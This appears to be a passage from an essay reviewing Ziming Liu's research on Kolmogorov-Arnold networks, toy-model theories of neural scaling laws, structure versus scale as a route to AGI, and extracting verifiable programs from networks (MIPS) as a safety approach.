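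Liu and his co-authors also broadened what they counted as a readable result. A formula is the most detailed kind, but a biologist may be satisfied to learn which inputs matter, or that two of them contribute independently. They added tools for finding such features to pykan, their open-source Python package for KANs. The package can also turn a network into a tree diagram, or compile a known formula into a KAN that the user can then train further on data. The compiler handled all 120 equations in a collection of Feynman's formulas. In tests, the tools recovered conserved quantities, the subject of Liu's early work, as well as symmetries and laws for how materials respond to stress.

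Other researchers have mostly changed the curves or the layout. Wav-KAN builds its curves from wavelets, which are short wave-like pulses, and *SW-KAN* (2026) uses a family of orthogonal polynomials. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) covers versions with Chebyshev polynomials and with radial basis functions, which are simple bumps around a centre. By August 2024, four months after the first KAN preprint, *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?* (2024) had applied KANs to particle physics and cited others for time series, graphs and images.

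### Does the architecture earn its cost?

Some critics objected that KANs and MLPs are the same because they can represent the same functions. Liu answered in *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that, by this logic, a human and a cup are the same because both consist of atoms. Networks with equal expressive power can still differ in how well they train, how well they generalize and how easily people can read them. A pruned KAN combines complicated units in simple ways, which Liu thinks is closer to how scientists write than an MLP's complicated combinations of simple units. He adds that a model does well when its inductive bias, the assumptions that make it favour some solutions, suits the task. If KANs are good at science, they must therefore be bad at something else, and he names vision and language as areas where MLPs have worked well.

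The reply is sound, but it makes the dispute an empirical one, and the original comparisons took the number of parameters into account but not the amount of computation. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, matched each in turn. The difference in computation is large. By their formula, a KAN connection with cubic splines on five intervals needs 262 arithmetic operations, against 2 for an MLP connection. They found the following:

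| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 general machine-learning datasets | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, about even on 1 |
| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP ahead on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP ahead on 1, no clear winner on the other |
| 8 formulas, equal parameters | KAN ahead on 7 |
| 8 formulas, equal computation | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about even |

Liu expected roughly this division of labour. A follow-up experiment by Yu and colleagues is more damaging, because MLPs given learnable splines in place of their fixed functions matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. The accuracy seems to come from the splines themselves, with little added by putting them on the connections. Yu and colleagues did not test readability, though, and an MLP with splines still mixes its inputs through tables of weights.

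Yu and colleagues also challenged the claim that KANs can learn new data without forgetting old data. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on five peaks along a line, one after another, and it learned each without forgetting the earlier ones, because adjusting one part of a spline leaves distant parts unchanged. Yu and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits in three successive groups. After the third group, the KANs scored 0% on the first two, while an MLP with 400,000 parameters still scored 74% and 65%. Liu and colleagues had called their test extremely simple and doubted that the result would carry over to problems with many inputs.

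Later benchmarks have produced conflicting results. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 classification datasets, almost the reverse of Yu's result on general machine-learning data. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller than the best MLP and therefore faster to train. KANs have done well on differential equations. *SW-KAN* cites a version by Wang and colleagues that was more accurate than MLPs and converged faster on a range of solid mechanics problems.

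*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) offers a good explanation for the disagreement. The task was to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. When the MLP had a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the gap shrank to less than 0.0001, and the winner depended on whether the budget was measured in training passes or seconds. KANs still used their parameters more efficiently at sizes between about 400 and 10,000 parameters. They also tended to succeed more often given the same number of passes, but not given the same time. A published advantage for KANs may therefore come partly from comparing them with an untuned MLP.

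### Do larger KANs stay readable?

These benchmarks measure accuracy, but readability was the original motivation for KANs. Most of the evidence on readability comes from Liu's own examples, which suggest that KANs quickly become harder to read as they grow. Liu and colleagues turned three KANs of increasing size into formulas for the knot signature. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 71.9% and then 84.0%, but the last formula is a hard-to-read combination of nested exponentials, sines and tangents. DeepMind's mathematicians had reached 83.1% with a single fraction, λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²). A KAN came close to that fraction only after Liu and colleagues set it to search for a ratio of polynomials.

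A problem from solid-state physics had a similar result. The boundary between materials that trap electrons and those that let them move had a known formula, E + eᵖ = λ cosh p. Converting the network to a formula automatically produced a long expression with 97.1% accuracy. A hypothetical user who simplified the network by hand got a shorter expression with 95.4% accuracy, but found the cosh term only by guessing it.

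Small networks can also be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues used five layers when they built Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), by hand, but training produced a version with two. Two are enough because the rule equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which physicists know as adding rapidities. Someone who had never heard of rapidity might discover it from this network, or might see only six unexplained curves. The trained network also depends on its random starting values. In *KAN 2.0*, two runs on the formula for relativistic mass gave different networks, one of which included a variable that the formula did not need.

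Another reason to keep KANs small is that each connection carries many parameters. *seqKAN* (2025) argues that KANs are therefore a viable alternative only when they can do the job with considerably fewer and narrower layers. Liu and colleagues themselves consider KANs a poor fit for the standard benchmarks for finding formulas automatically, because a KAN can fit data well without any formula behind it. They present it instead as a tool for a scientist who looks at the curves, makes a guess and tests it.

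## Scaling laws, large models and the case for safety

The networks Liu analyzes are tiny compared with the language models people use every day, so his findings might not hold for those models. He took up this problem in a series of blog posts that he began in December 2025, partly to prepare for a course at Tsinghua called Physics of AI.

### Observation before theory

In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025), Liu compares AI research to astronomy around 1600. Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions, Johannes Kepler found that their orbits were ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force. Liu puts AI mostly at Tycho's stage and considers even its observations poor, since most researchers track only a few performance scores. Larger models kept getting better, so the field could skip understanding them. Liu calls this a "cognitive debt" and says the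 field will eventually have to make up the missing work, but he gives no example of a problem it has already caused.

He blames publishing culture for much of the problem. By his account, a conference paper needs either a large gain in performance or a compelling story, so he spends far too much time packaging his results as stories and discards results that don't fit. He proposes publishing partial observations from toy models, ideally ones small enough to run in a single notebook on an ordinary processor. Researchers usually drop a toy model once they get the result they wanted. Liu would have them keep playing with it until they understand it from every angle, even if this may not improve anything. He posted notes of this kind on most days of January 2026.

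In *Physics of AI* (2026), he defines the subject as finding out which models show which phenomena on which data, and treats explaining why as a bonus. He considers a phenomenon understood when his predictions broadly agree with new experiments. His example is the inverse relation between grokking time and weight decay in *Omnigrok*. The example is awkward because a rival theory of grokking predicts the same relation from a different mechanism.

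The usual objection to studying small models is that what happens in them may not happen in large ones. Liu answers in *What's the difference* (2026) that a phenomenon can become more pronounced with size, become less visible, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same cause. Critics concentrate on phenomena that become less visible, and he is betting on the other two kinds. He also thinks AI researchers have an easier task than physicists, because they can record every weight and already know the basic parts of the system. Large-scale behaviour must therefore have a small-scale explanation in principle, but he admits he has no idea yet how to find explanations that are also simple and useful.

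Liu writes that he would side more firmly with the scaling camp if everything turned out to shrink. But it is hard to see how he could lose the bet as stated, because almost anything in a large model could count as a transformed version of something in a small one unless somebody predicts the transformation beforehand.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues are more optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They believe a theory is already emerging and call it "learning mechanics". As evidence, they cite simplified networks that people can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, progress in separating the effects of different training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. Eric Michaud, Liu's co-author on *Omnigrok*, is one of the paper's fourteen authors.

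Their best practical example supports Liu too. In an interview with Imbue, which funds his research, Jamie Simon described a method for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. The method works because theorists identified which quantities must stay the same as the size changes.

Liu had written a few months earlier that it was premature to talk about AI's "Newtonian mechanics", and in his undated *Science of Deep Learning* syllabus he suggests that networks may be too complicated for a unified theory, at least for now. His position is closer to that of Simon and colleagues than it sounds. They concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and they set a higher standard by asking for a mathematical account from first principles, whereas Liu would often accept a qualitative insight.

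### Learning skills in order of use

Scaling laws are a fairer test of toy models because they give numbers that can be checked against large models. A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power law, yet particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained both by supposing that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used quanta first. A quantum might be a single fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list.

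Suppose that a prediction depends on the kth skill with probability pₖ, and that these probabilities fall as k^(−(α+1)). Let the average loss be b on predictions whose skill the model lacks and a on the rest. After n skills the overall loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α. So the gap between the loss and its floor, a, shrinks as n^(−α).

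If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). The loss falls more slowly with more data. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the last skill it learns from D examples is the one where D × pₙ just reaches that number, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, doubling the parameters removes about 24% of the loss above the floor, and doubling the data removes about 18%.

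Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to match these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one a network had to report whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, but because some subtasks appeared more often than others, the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. The mechanism therefore works when the data have the assumed structure.

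It is much less certain that language consists of discrete skills whose frequencies follow a power law. In Pythia, a family of open language models, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent α of 0.083, once Michaud and colleagues excluded the largest model, which did not fit. If the theory is right, the frequency of the k-th most common skill should fall as k^(−1.083). The researchers took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest model predicted well, and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill. Their sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the expected −1.08, but only weakly, since the same range would allow α to be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. Most predictions also improved gradually over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if each prediction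 depends on many skills. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

Liu's *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) includes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The model predicts that loss falls as fast with training steps as with model size, which fits published results somewhat better than the quantization model does. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Law* (2024), by Jinyeop Song, Liu and colleagues, subtasks compete for neurons, and the loss on each is inversely proportional to the number of neurons it gets. Liu and Tegmark's *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) found that networks trained on y = x² contained several copies of the same small solution, and that averaging more copies made the error fall in inverse proportion to network size.

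### Too many features for the space

In the quantization model, the exponent depends on the data, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposed a mechanism in which it mostly does not. Yizhou Liu led the work, which was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference. The mechanism is based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a language model may represent a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

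Three arrows can be perpendicular to one another in ordinary space, but a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it picks up a false signal, and the loss grows with the square of the overlap. If an arrow has length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Its squared overlap with a randomly chosen direction also averages 1/m, and a careful arrangement cannot do much better when the arrows far outnumber the dimensions. Doubling the width m therefore halves the error, however often each feature occurs.

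To test this, they trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and recover them. With ordinary weight decay, the network kept only the most frequent features, which gave weak superposition. The loss was then the total frequency of the features left out, as in the quantization model, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Reversing the weight decay, so that it pushed each feature's arrow towards length 1, gave strong superposition. The loss then fell as about 1/m for several different frequency distributions, but it fell faster than 1/m when the data was very uneven, with frequencies falling faster than about k^(−1.5).

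Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the squared overlaps in the final layer fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), which is close to the predicted exponent of 1 but outside the stated error. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues say depth should contribute a similar amount.

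"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" suggests encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. This is in tension with Liu's work on readable networks, because overlapping features are harder to tell apart. If superposition is what makes language models efficient, they may be hard to read partly because of what makes them perform well.

### Training time and depth

Two papers from February 2026 extended the theory. In one, Liu and colleagues derived the one-third law for training time from softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities and needs very large scores to make a confident prediction. If β is the size of the scores, the loss falls as 1/β and the rate at which training increases β falls as 1/β², so β grows as the cube root of time and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). The other, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti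 and colleagues, 2026), found that loss falls roughly as one over the number of layers, probably because most layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. In October, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the depth law in simplified transformers with nonlinear attention, but not in those with linear attention.

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined the three laws for training time t, width m and depth ℓ:

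loss = A/t^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + a constant.

The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N rises as m³, so the loss above the constant should fall as N^(−1/3). An earlier reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla models found an exponent of 0.35. In this account, data and architecture affect A, B and C but not the exponents.

An exponent of one third is four times the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured in Pythia. Much of the gap probably comes from the fitting, because the newer papers first subtract a constant for the part of language that no model can predict, and the earlier fit apparently did not. Liu and Gore also suggest that theories based on the data may describe early training, while their own exponents may describe the later stages. They present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing,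 particularly for width and depth.

These papers are the best evidence for Liu's bet on small models. A fact about vectors and a few lines of calculus gave exponents close to those of models with billions of parameters. But the rough values were already known, so the papers mostly explain the exponents rather than predict them, and a successful prediction would be stronger evidence.

Other toy models have offered less definite lessons. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), by Liu, Yizhou Liu, Gore and Tegmark, treats the learning rate as something like a temperature and derives advice on how to lower the rate during training. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024), Qiyao Liang, Liu and colleagues trained image generators to draw a bright spot at a given position. The generators learned the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately,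 so they could combine familiar values in new pairs, but they were poor at filling in values they had never seen.

### Structure or scale

Liu makes his most ambitious claim about large models in *Achieving AGI Intelligently* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Liu concedes that scaling alone could eventually reach it, given unlimited energy and data. He describes scaling as collecting examples until nothing is unfamiliar, and he expects it to run short of both energy and data.

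Liu would rather build in structure, because structure allows compression. One can describe a snowflake briefly by stating that a pattern repeats, but listing every point would be endless. Liu sorts tasks by how far they compress. "Physics-like" tasks reduce to short formulas, "chemistry-like" tasks have clear but approximate structure, and "biology-like" tasks are mostly statistical. He rates symbolic programs as excellent only on physics-like tasks, ordinary networks as good only on biology-like tasks, and "structuralist" models, such as KANs, as good on all three kinds.

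That last rating is largely a hope, since KANs have mostly performed worse than ordinary networks on images and sound. The proposal is also missing a central part, abstraction, which is the ability to compare structures and reuse them. Liu regards it as one of the main obstacles to AGI and says he has no complete solution.

His own experiment from February 2026 gives the idea some support. Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of planetary motion. It predicted the orbits accurately, but they found no sign that it represented gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford traced part of the failure to the way Vafa's model encoded positions. The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added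 noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to tolerate its own small errors.

The transformer still didn't learn Newton's account until they limited how far back it could look. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to predict the next one:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

When the network received two past positions, a linear readout of its internal activity recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it received 100, the readout recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). So the same architecture learned something like Newton's physics or Kepler's geometry, depending on how many past positions it received.

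A simple restriction led a network to learn the force law, which training on 20 billion tokens had not done. But the Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force law would cope better with unfamiliar situations, which is the advantage that would matter most. They also had to know in advance that two positions were enough and that they should look for force, which nobody knows when the law is unknown.

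Large general models, meanwhile, have done very well on highly structured problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems, and general models have since moved on to research mathematics. These results make it less likely that the field must change course soon. They are still consistent with Liu's concession that ordinary networks are inefficient at such tasks rather than incapable of them, and they do not test his further claim that models of the physical world will stay out of reach without the right structure.

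Liu's case is stronger on efficiency. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This counts against the belief that size alone drives progress, but it is weaker support for structure in Liu's sense, because "better algorithms" covers any improvement in method.

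### From networks to verifiable programs

In his thesis, Liu asks, "How can we trust systems we do not understand?" This is a safety question, but he has written very little about safety. He and his co-authors hoped that modular networks would be safer and more controllable, and his sixteen-week syllabus has a week on mechanistic interpretability but none on safety. In his blog posts, he defends understanding mainly for the insight and efficiency it brings. Simon and colleagues make the case for safety more explicitly, arguing that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

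Tegmark is the one with a developed safety agenda. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should come with mathematical proof that it meets requirements set by people. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could rely on a small, simple checker without trusting the AI that produced the proof. But proving anything useful about billions of weights is very hard, so Tegmark wants to let a network learn a task, extract what it has learned as an ordinary program, and then verify that program and run it instead of the network.

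MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, is an early attempt at the extraction. Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues, including Liu and Tegmark, introduced it in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). It works on recurrent networks, whose running memory is a list of numbers. Adding two binary numbers from right to left illustrates the steps:

1. Train the smallest recurrent network that does the task. For addition, it only has to remember whether there is a carry.
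2. Simplify the network by rewriting its memory in ways that leave the outputs unchanged, so that more of its weights become zeros or whole numbers.
3. Look for memory states that gather at separate points, and label the points with integers. Here there should be two, for carry and no carry. The network then reduces to a table with eight rows, one for each combination of two input digits and a carry.
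4. Search for a short formula that reproduces the table, and write it as Python code. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks, and GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how MIPS would do against current models. The more lasting result is that MIPS solved its tasks without training on human-written code.

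The method is severely limited because it needs a small recurrent network whose memory falls into separate states. It fails when the information is spread out or continuous. It also produces a program without a proof that the program is correct. Someone still has to state exactly what the program should do, which is easy for addition and very hard for a request such as "give honest advice". Michaud and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to handle larger models, in which researchers would list a network's quanta, translate them into something like code, and run that. But their grouping method only collected examples of skills and didn't show how the network carried them out.

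Experience with large models suggests that this is far away. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working directly on practical safety problems. They had found progress towards full explanation disappointing. Partial understanding can still help with safety. A monitor that reads some of a network's internal activity is useful even if it catches only some problems, but a program that replaces a network has to capture everything important the network does.
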